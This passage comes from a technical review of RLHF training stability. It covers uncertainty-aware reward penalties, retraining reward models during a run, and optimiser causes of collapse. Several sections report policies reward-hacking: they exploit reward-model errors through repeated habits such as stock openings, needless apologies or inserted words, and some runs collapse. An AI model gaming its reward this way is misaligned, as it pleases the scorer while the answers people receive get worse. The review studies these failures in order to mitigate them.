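| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21, 29.25 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12, 32.13 | 39% | 16% |

The average result didn't change significantly in any of the seven combinations, but bad outcomes became rarer in all of them, which benefits a developer who can do only one run. Each side had 80 repetitions, so chance is a much less likely explanation than in most of this literature.

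The GPT-2 result is the most informative about reward-model errors. In the other experiments, Banerjee and colleagues drew each training reward at random from the scorer's range and defined the midpoint of that range as the true reward. The errors therefore averaged zero, so the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit.

A stronger KL penalty may also account for part of the effect. In the published algorithm, the penalty has a weight of 1 in ordinary PPO and a weight equal to the variance in the variance-aware version. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the penalty on responses with that range would be 33 times as strong. Policies that stay close to the same reference policy will end up with similar rewards. A run with a uniformly stronger penalty would show whether it matters that the variance-aware version penalizes uncertain responses more.

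### A penalty based on dropout

Dropout estimates uncertainty with even less compute. The reward model scores the same answer several times with different random parts of its network switched off, and the standard deviation of the scores measures its uncertainty. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) subtracted λ times this standard deviation from the reward in PPO runs with policies about the size of GPT-2. The runs lasted 1,200 steps and had no KL penalty, which made reward hacking more likely.

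Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, 200 steps apart. A change counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude judge's score fell. Without the uncertainty penalty, 14.45% of changes met this definition, compared with 11.33% at λ = 0.1 and 10.94% at λ = 0.5. The 95% intervals for the difference from no penalty were −8.98 to +2.73 percentage points at λ = 0.1 and −9.38 to +2.34 at λ = 0.5. Both include zero, so the penalty may have had no effect, and Abahana calls the evidence directional.

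The full counts make the result look weaker still. Each row below covers 256 changes.

| Uncertainty penalty | Both scores rose | Reward rose, judge's score fell | Both fell | Reward fell, judge's score rose | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 37 | 27 | 30 | 136 |
| λ = 0.1 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 28 | 151 |
| λ = 0.5 | 19 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 154 |

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, the first four outcomes would be about equally common, with around 30 each in the top row. The actual counts are close to that, so many of the changes labelled as reward hacking may be ordinary variation between two sampled answers. The stronger penalty also reduced clear improvements from 26 to 19 and did not reduce the number of cases in which both scores fell.

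In separate runs with an ordinary KL penalty and no uncertainty penalty, reward hacking accounted for only 0.8% of changes at both β = 0.005 and β = 0.01. But those policies hardly improved, and in more than half of the comparisons neither score changed. At β = 0.03 the share was 9.4%, so reward hacking did not consistently fall as β increased.

The design was also a hard test for an uncertainty penalty. Abahana used only four dropout passes per answer, too few for a precise estimate, and all four came from the same reward model and shared its mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that dropout, like an ensemble, may underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Some experiments outside language models have found much larger reductions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), for example, reports a 93.6% reduction in small grid worlds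 with simulated annotators.

### Intervals and reweighted advantages

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Pan and colleagues, applies uncertainty to GRPO's advantages instead of the rewards. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the score, such as the value that the true score has a 10% chance of falling below. The model learns these quantiles from numerical ratings rather than comparisons, using a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 90% quantile, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up until only about a tenth of the ratings exceed it.

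Pan and colleagues use the median as the score. To get ranges around the medians, they take the narrowest blocks of neighbouring quantiles and widen them until they contain the true rating for 90% of a held-out calibration set. This widening is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage without assuming a particular shape for the errors.

During training, the width of a response's range gives an estimate of its noise variance. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate of the real differences in quality, called the signal variance. The new advantage is

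A = [signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the response)] · (r − μ) / √(signal variance).

Suppose the reward model assigns a noise variance of 100 to the response mistakenly scored 20 in the earlier group, and a variance of 1 to each of the others, which scored 8, 4 and 4. The variance of the scores is 43 and the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves a signal variance of 17.25.

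| | First response, the best | Second | Third | Fourth, overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 | +1.68 |
| Reweighted | −0.23 | −1.14 | −1.14 | +0.39 |

The overrated response is now reinforced much less. But the best response still has a negative advantage, because the method subtracts the unweighted mean of 9, which includes the inflated score. Applying the same reliability weights to the mean would lower it to about 6.1 and make the best response's advantage positive.

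Reweighting keeps GRPO from amplifying tiny score differences. In the earlier group with scores between 3.00 and 3.05, any realistic noise estimate exceeds the score variance, so the signal variance drops almost to zero and the policy learns very little from the group.

It is unknown whether any of this stabilises training. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking and improves final answers, but their table of results covers only how accurately each reward model predicts ratings on fixed data, for the half of the test set on which it is most confident. On UltraFeedback, their method explained 79.4% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative and 56.3% for a reward model without uncertainty estimates, which was tested on a random half. The ranges do help identify reliable scores on familiar answers. Pan and colleagues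 leave a broader evaluation in online training to future work.

The coverage guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Online training breaks this assumption because the policy's responses keep changing. A range that contains the true rating 90% of the time on calibration data might do so only half the time at step 500, and detecting the change would require new ratings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the ranges unreliable and propose recalibrating them during training.

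## Experiments that change the reward during training

As a policy changes during training, its responses become less like the ones a frozen reward model learned from. In Ono and colleagues' runs, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses fell towards 50%. This suggests that training would stay stable for longer if developers kept judging the policy's own responses and correcting the reward. Some researchers have tested this by retraining the reward model on new labels, while others correct the reward without new labels.

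### Fresh labels from people

Updating the reward model during training is older than RLHF for chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While an agent trained, people chose between video clips of its recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model learned from their choices. The researchers also trained reward models only on clips from the start of a run. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

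Bai and colleagues applied a slower version to language models. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best current policies. About once a week, the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They suspected that their earlier reward models were unreliable at high scores because the data contained too few very good responses.

One experiment compared two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's data came only from early models' responses. The second model's data came in equal parts from early models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Since the amount of data and the training settings were the same, the source of the responses must explain the difference. But the experiment measured how good the answers were, not how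 long training could continue before they got worse.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured overoptimisation over four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer to each. A new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learned from these choices. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against it with PPO for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. The study varied three parts of this loop and repeated almost every configuration eight times.

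| Part of the loop | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round, all rounds together, or a sample from every round | All rounds together |
| Reward | The latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all of them, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference between the latest, the mean and averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original model, the last round's final policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The original model |

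In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even beyond that point, regardless of the reward model's training data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A little overoptimisation remained in every configuration after the fourth round.

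Training the reward model on the data from all rounds so far gave the highest gold reward, but by the fourth round the model had four times as many comparisons as in the first. More data reduces overoptimisation by itself, so the reward model trained only on the latest round is a better test of staleness. That model had the same number of comparisons in every round but withstood optimisation much better in the fourth than in the first, so recent responses do seem to help.

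The improvement may be larger than developers would see in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so Wolf and colleagues probably started with a very weak one. Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, did better throughout. At that size, taking the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores came close to retraining on all the data.

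Switching to a better reward model did not repair a policy that was already overoptimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the gold reward fell again in the second round, and its average stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to learn from. When training started from blended weights, results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

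This is a problem for the hypothesis, because correcting the reward within one continuous run resembles the option that failed. But the policies in this experiment trained for thousands of steps before each correction, and by then they were already damaged. Christiano and colleagues corrected their reward model continually, which may prevent such damage.

Repeated rounds may also never reach a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on responses from a policy optimised against it. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated a rare response by one point, and that response made up 69% of the optimal policy's output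 at β = 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.7 points would cut its share to 10%, so the next round's data would be very different.

### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Retraining a whole reward model at every step would take too much compute. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update only a small part of the reward model and give it extra information about the policy. They describe a run that collapsed because the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy learned to keep apologising.

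They argue that a policy's internal activity can reveal when it is exploiting the reward model. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, then compared the internal states that the responses produced. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. This separation may simply reflect the different words in the responses, which an ordinary reward model also takes as input.

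The new method, R2M, makes a second version of the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score, using the policy's internal states for every token. It then mixes the two versions. At first it uses only the original list. Depending on the experiment, the original list's weight falls to 0.7 about 37% of the way through training or to 0.6 about 44% of the way through, and then stays there.

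After each policy update, R2M also takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It trains the scoring layer and the component that reads the policy's internal states on these pairs, leaving the rest of the reward model frozen. No person or gold model checks the pairs. If a response with a needless apology still gets the top score after the reward model takes the internal states into account, the update trains the reward model to favor it even more strongly.

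An additional loss is meant to widen the gaps between scores when the responses become similar. But it first standardises each group's scores, as GRPO does, so multiplying all the gaps by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore encourage one response to stand out from the others, but it can't directly widen the gaps.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a Llama-3-8B policy trained with RLOO.

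| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen, after extra training on UltraFeedback's labels | 30.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated during the run | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the internal states | 25.4% |
| R2M without any updates | 24.4% |

The noise test is good evidence that the internal states contain useful information. The results also show that updating a reward model on its own outputs is risky. When a Pythia policy was trained to summarise posts, updating only the reward model's scoring layer reduced the policy's win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, whereas R2M raised it to 81.6%.

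R2M's accuracy on fixed UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% for the original reward model to between 77% and 79%. The policy moved further from the reference policy during training than it did with a frozen reward model, yet its final answers were better. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that R2M resists overoptimisation. But they tracked the reward, loss and KL divergence during training and compared answer quality only at the end, so their results are stronger evidence that R2M produces better final policies than that it keeps training stable for longer.

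### Penalties written during the run

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model unchanged and use a method called Dynalize to subtract penalties from its scores. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses to 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each response had a positive advantage. It looks for an undesirable pattern that high-scoring responses share and describes it in a sentence or two. Dynalize accepts at most one new penalty at a time, and only if the pattern appears in responses to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it.

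A smaller language model then checks every response for all the habits on the list. The reward is

reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the response).

Dynalize drops the penalty for a habit when none of the sampled responses shows that habit any more. It adds and removes penalties in the background, so training doesn't wait for new ones.

A penalty works only if some of the 16 responses in a group avoid the habit. If 12 of the 16 show it, the penalty lowers their advantages by 0.125 and raises those of the other four by 0.375. If all 16 show it, the penalty doesn't change any of the advantages, so it is important to catch a habit before it appears in every response.

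Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model came from LitBench, a public dataset of people's preferences between stories.

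The experiments measured quality with outside benchmarks. MindEval uses a language model to rate conversations with 50 simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 6, while EQ-Bench Creative Writing gives each of 96 stories a score out of 100. In the table, "late average" is the average over the versions tested between steps 150 and 200.

| Task and reward | Benchmark peak | Late average | Step 200 | Reward model's late score |
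|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. With the penalties, the benchmark results improved for longer, peaked higher, and fell much less after the peak. The penalised policies ended with lower scores from the reward model, but weaker optimisation alone does not explain their higher peaks, because stopping the ordinary runs early could not have produced them.

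### The habits that spread

Dynalize found 20 habits in counselling and 15 in creative writing. The counselling habits included asking several questions at once, opening with filler such as "Okay, so" and explaining a technique at length without being asked. Many are harmless in a single reply and become a problem only when they recur across many replies. By the end of training with the reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one habit, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties added, the average was below two.

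Without penalties, about 60% of replies eventually started with "Okay". That opening spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it. Common habits usually persisted at a low rate after Dynalize penalised them, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

In creative writing, almost every story from the unpenalised policy contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The policy's habits also spread to the reasoning it wrote before each story, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

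The size of the benefit is uncertain for three reasons. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, though scores from two other judges showed similar or larger gains in counselling. About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural, unformulaic language. The instructions to GLM 5.2 already listed formulaic openings and stacked questions as typical problems, so the penalties and this criterion targeted similar flaws. Baldo and colleagues also did not compare Dynalize with a fixed list of penalties written in advance. Such a list might work nearly as well, in which case changing the reward during training would matter less than penalising the right habits.

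Another experiment tested whether longer conversations would discourage the habits. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included any repetition between replies. With the reward model alone, the score still rose as MindEval results fell, and some of the same habits appeared. With Dynalize, MindEval results again stayed high.

### Retraining on the discovered habits

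Baldo and colleagues tried to repair a counselling reward model using a list of habits, with examples of each. They collected responses that showed none of the habits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They paired each with a response to the same prompt that showed at least one habit, and marked the habit-free response as preferred. They then added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples and trained a new reward model.

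The new reward model picked the preferred response in 78.61% of test comparisons, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy was trained against it, MindEval results again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues report that the policy mostly developed different habits that exploited the reward model. These included curt sign-offs such as "Talk soon" and detailed orders about what the patient should do. The curtness may be an overcorrection, since many of the old habits involved padding and the new pairs marked padded replies as worse.

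However, several of the 15 habits found in this run closely resemble old ones. The policy still asked several questions at once, repeated what the patient had just said and lectured about clinical reasons. It therefore seems that the retraining left some of the original weaknesses in place and that the policy also found others. The nearly unchanged accuracy doesn't show how much of each occurred, because it is an average over the whole test set and doesn't separately measure how the reward model scores these habits.

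This is strong evidence against the idea that one targeted repair will make a reward model safe to optimise. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because nobody judged the new pairs afresh. The original reward model helped to choose the preferred responses, so its preferences carried over into the new data. Wolf and colleagues used fresh labels from a gold model, and their policies improved over several rounds, though this never eliminated overoptimisation. Bukharin and colleagues also got longer runs with adversarial training done before the policy started learning.

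### What updating costs

People have to supply new labels while training continues, or training has to pause while they do. Christiano and colleagues needed between 15 minutes and five hours of human time for most tasks, but judging a game clip takes only a few seconds. Language models need far more comparisons, and later comparisons may be harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on responses from early models but only 67% accurate on those from RLHF policies. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so comparisons from a single policy cover a narrower range of responses. To limit this, Bai and colleagues collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

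Dynalize replaces human labels with computation, because a second language model must check every response. It also can't prevent a habit from emerging, because it must detect the habit before it can write a penalty.

Changing the reward during training can destabilise it. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a retrained reward model might score every response two points higher than before. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the shift would have no effect. PPO, however, compares each reward with a prediction learned from the old scores. Until that prediction adjusts, every response looks two points better relative to it than it should, so PPO can reinforce even bad responses.

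Christiano and colleagues therefore kept the average and spread of the rewards constant and chose algorithms that cope well with changing rewards. For the robots, they also had to encourage more exploration. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also collected labels throughout training, up to 6,800 per game, most of them early on. They rescaled the rewards every 100,000 steps and say the spread they chose was important for stability.

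A changing reward also makes a run harder to monitor. The score may rise because the answers are improving or only because the reward model now gives the same answers higher scores. R2M, for example, gave higher rewards than the frozen reward model throughout training, but those rewards came from different scorers. Developers need a fixed, independent measure of quality to tell whether the answers have improved.

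The most serious risk is that the policy and the reward model go wrong together. New data corrects a reward model only if the labels are better than its current scores. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes this problem in tasks outside language modelling, where the observed reward includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. A reward model that kept learning from everything the agent experienced would learn the bonus too. Freezing the reward model avoided this, but in one run the policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and the policy's predicted reward rose far above what was achievable while its true performance collapsed.

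Even a well-corrected reward may work only for the policy whose behaviour prompted the corrections. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that rewards learned during one run can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired rewards mostly did train new policies successfully. But in a simulation of glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair, because nobody has corrected the reward for behaviour that might appear later.

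## Experiments on the optimiser

Even with a correct reward, a run can fail because of how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Researchers can see how much instability remains without a learned reward model by studying runs in which a program checks the answers to mathematics and programming problems. The program can also make mistakes, but it is usually right when a problem has a known numerical answer.

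Training runs on checkable problems also collapse. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on such problems with five GRPO-style recipes, some of which penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose for a while and then dropped abruptly under every recipe. Researchers have traced such collapses to several causes, all of which can also occur in RLHF, because the training loop is the same apart from the reward.

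### Updates on old samples

In a simple training loop, the system waits for the slowest response in each batch. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by having some machines generate responses while others update the policy. The responses then come from a policy that is several updates old.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with plain GRPO and pass-or-fail rewards. They varied the learning rate and S, the number of updates before the machines that generate text receive the new weights. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. For example, if a run with S = 4 is stable up to a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, a run with S = 16 should be stable only up to about 1 × 10⁻⁶. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before the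 collapse.

A lower learning rate can therefore prevent a collapse or only postpone it, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases until the collapse happens. If training with one reward model stays stable for twice as many steps as training with another, but at half the learning rate, the choice of reward model may have had no effect on stability.

Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how errors build up, in which old samples bias each update. The bias grows with both S and the learning rate until the machines generating samples get new weights. If it keeps pointing the same way, the policy drifts steadily out of the region where its updates are reliable. *GAC* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared samples 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates old and found that instability increased with age. Successive gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions when the samples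 were fresh, but lined up when they were old.

A few responses can also dominate the update. To correct for a response's age, the algorithm weights it by how much more or less likely it has become since the policy generated it. Four responses with equal weights count as four samples. If one has a weight of 10 and the others 1, the effective number of samples is (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (100 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.6. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) links this effect to the collapse of a Qwen2.5-7B run whose samples were 10 updates old. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), old samples did milder harm, slowing Qwen3-8B's progress over the first 400 steps.

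### Two programs that disagree about probabilities

Most systems use one program to write responses quickly and another to train on them. Both run the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The average difference is tiny, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities can differ by about 1, so one program assigns the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

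*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch matters by building a writing program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The researchers compared it with the ordinary writing program by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each, using fresh samples and one update per batch. With the ordinary program, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched program, the reward reached 0.753 and the held-out score reached 0.534. Because nothing else differed between the runs, this is unusually direct evidence that the mismatch alone can destabilise training.

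This happens because the optimiser improves the policy as the training program computes it, but the writing program produces the responses. In the first 10 steps of a smaller experiment, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with the matched program.

The mismatch was also hard to detect. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the estimated KL divergence between the old and updated policies hardly differed from the healthy run's. Capping the correction for individual tokens and discarding responses with a large total mismatch gave almost the same reward curve as the matched program, which is slower.

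*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch grows during training and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. If so, the mismatch results partly from how the policy changes, and a run that starts out stable can become unstable later.

### Responses that become alike

As the policy concentrates on responses that training has already reinforced, other good responses can disappear because the policy rarely samples them. With a correct pass-or-fail reward, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which would preserve the mix of correct solutions. When a run settles on one solution method, the loss of the others therefore comes from the training process rather than the objective.

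Verma describes an extreme case in which a model with 14 billion parameters was trained to repair bugs in real software. The reward was 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the responses shrank to about four tokens. The reward was accurate, but nearly every group consisted entirely of failures, so the policy learned from only a few atypical groups.

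Huang and colleagues propose that accuracy collapses once a policy has too few solution methods left. To prevent this, they suggest four methods to the policy for each training problem and penalise it if some gain probability much faster than others. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary recipe. Adding the suggestions to plain GRPO without the penalty left its score at 43.3%, so the suggestions alone do not explain the gain. With 128 attempts per problem, the lead grew to 32.6 points, as one would expect if the policy had kept more methods.

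They also offer a warning signal that measures whether the responses in a group push the network's outputs in the same direction. It equals 1 if the pushes are unrelated and the group size if they are identical. In their GRPO run, it passed their alarm threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. It might be less informative for multiple-choice questions, where Huang and colleagues note that losing methods need not cause a collapse.

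### Averaging over tokens or over responses

An algorithm has to combine the updates for thousands of tokens. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong answer has 900 tokens and an advantage of −1.

| | Push on each token of the correct answer | Push on each token of the wrong answer | Wrong answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response first | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% |
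| Average over all tokens together | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 90% |

Averaging the loss within each response penalises each token of a long wrong answer only lightly, which can encourage longer wrong answers. Averaging over all tokens removes that bias but lets long responses dominate the update.

Entropy had become steady in Verma's bug-repair run, but the reward was declining. In a later version, Verma switched to averaging within each response, and the reward was stable for the first time. That version also introduced partial credit for unfinished repairs, so it is impossible to say which change helped. *Nemotron-Cascade* provides cleaner evidence from a similar switch, which coincided with 200 more stable steps under a learned reward model. Huang and colleagues saw collapses with both kinds of averaging, so neither is enough to ensure stability.

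The last version of Verma's run was stable for 146 steps and, by most of the usual measures, was the most stable in the series, but the model learned almost nothing. Its reward drifted down from about 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

A related decision is how to divide a reward within a response. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*S2T-RLHF*, 2026) argue that a learned reward model judges only the whole response, so dividing its score directly among the tokens can amplify the noise. Their method divides the score first among sentences and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. They report steadier training.

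### An inaccurate value model

PPO has an extra source of error in its value model, the network that predicts reward. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), many developers have abandoned PPO for simpler methods because an accurate value model is difficult and costly to train.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that excluding responses that hit the length limit can harm the value model. Developers often exclude them because the reward for an unfinished answer is unreliable. Suppose half the responses finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the other half hit the limit and score 0. A value model trained on all of them predicts 0.3, so finished responses have an average advantage of +0.3 and the policy learns to finish. A value model trained only on finished responses predicts 0.6, so their average advantage is zero and nothing encourages the policy to finish.

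This happened when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on programming problems. When they excluded unfinished responses from both networks' updates, the reward among finished responses improved, but the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. Excluding them only from the policy's updates worked better, although the reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to problems whose rewards vary a lot, which produce the largest errors and so dominate the value model's training. They give these problems less weight and train the value model on smaller batches. With all three changes, PPO stayed stable for the full 200 to 300 updates on programming, mathematics and search tasks. Its best scores were respectively 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47% higher than ordinary PPO's, in relative terms. They ran each method only once per task,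 so the small gain in mathematics could be due to chance.

The reward model can affect the value model too. Developers often start the value model from a copy of the reward model, since both predict a number from text. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), PPO runs set up this way failed from the outset on problems that need long reasoning, as responses became shorter and accuracy fell. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so even a copy of an accurate one may give poor predictions for unfinished responses.

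### What the KL penalty does depends on how it is computed

Developers cannot calculate the KL divergence exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. They estimate it from the tokens the policy has written. With r for the reference policy's probability of a token divided by the current policy's, the two common estimators are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r.

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence, and K3 is less noisy. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that they can affect training quite differently. The effect also depends on whether developers subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which the software differentiates.

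A case with two possible answers shows why. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the current policy gives answer A either 60% or 90%. The table shows the average pull back towards the reference policy, measured as the slope of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A, alongside the results of Shah and colleagues' training runs.

| Estimator and placement | Pull at 60% | Pull at 90% | Training runs |
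|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | Full or partial collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the true gradient of the KL divergence. K1 in the loss has no effect on average, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When the policy gives answer A a 90% probability, K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for the neglected answer B, so B receives the larger penalty and becomes even rarer. K1 is −1.61 for B, and this negative penalty raises B's reward. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, is biased but pushes the policy in the right direction.

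The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Training with K3 in the reward failed at every coefficient. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better final accuracy. For Qwen at a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative improvement over the other stable version was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. A description of a run with a KL penalty is therefore incomplete unless it includes the estimator and where it was applied.

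### Runs with and without the penalty

In the same experiments, smaller penalty coefficients led to higher accuracy when the samples were fresh and either stable version was used, which is a reason to drop the penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero on the grounds that a penalty can do harm when the reward is exact, and *Stable Asynchrony* omits the penalty because it limits learning. Staying near the starting model is less useful when there are no reward errors to exploit.

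However, the penalty also protects against the optimiser's errors. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on samples up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable. Either of the two stable versions of the penalty prevented this with a coefficient of only 0.005. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed on tasks with rare rewards when the coefficient went from 0.04 to zero. Its models were trained from scratch, and its penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the latest samples. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves on each batch, rather than keeping it near a fixed starting model.

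*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, keeps the KL penalty in long training runs because the penalty maintains entropy. The penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so NVIDIA occasionally replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current policy.

Whether the penalty preserves useful variety depends on the starting model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six coefficients with a small Qwen model and compared the penalty with a method that retrains on correct solutions found earlier. At a coefficient of 0.3, the policy solved 82.5% of problems in a meal-planning task within eight attempts, slightly more than the retraining method's 79.7%, and its solutions were much more varied. In a mathematics task, the policy solved only 20.7% at the same coefficient, against 81.6% for the retraining method. The starting model already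 wrote varied solutions to the planning task, so keeping the policy close to it did little harm.

The penalty can also become too weak to correct a policy that has moved far from the reference. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that may decline to answer. If p is the probability of answering, the effects of the reward and the penalty on the log-odds of answering both contain the factor p(1 − p), and both shrink towards zero as p does. With a reference probability of 50%, the penalty's effect is 0.21 when p is 12% but only 0.007 when p is 0.1%. The policy can then get stuck declining to answer, even though the entropy of its wording looks normal.

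The case for some penalty is stronger with a learned reward model. But the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, and Huang and colleagues' runs show that it doesn't reliably prevent collapse even when the answers are checkable.

### Two diagnoses from late 2026

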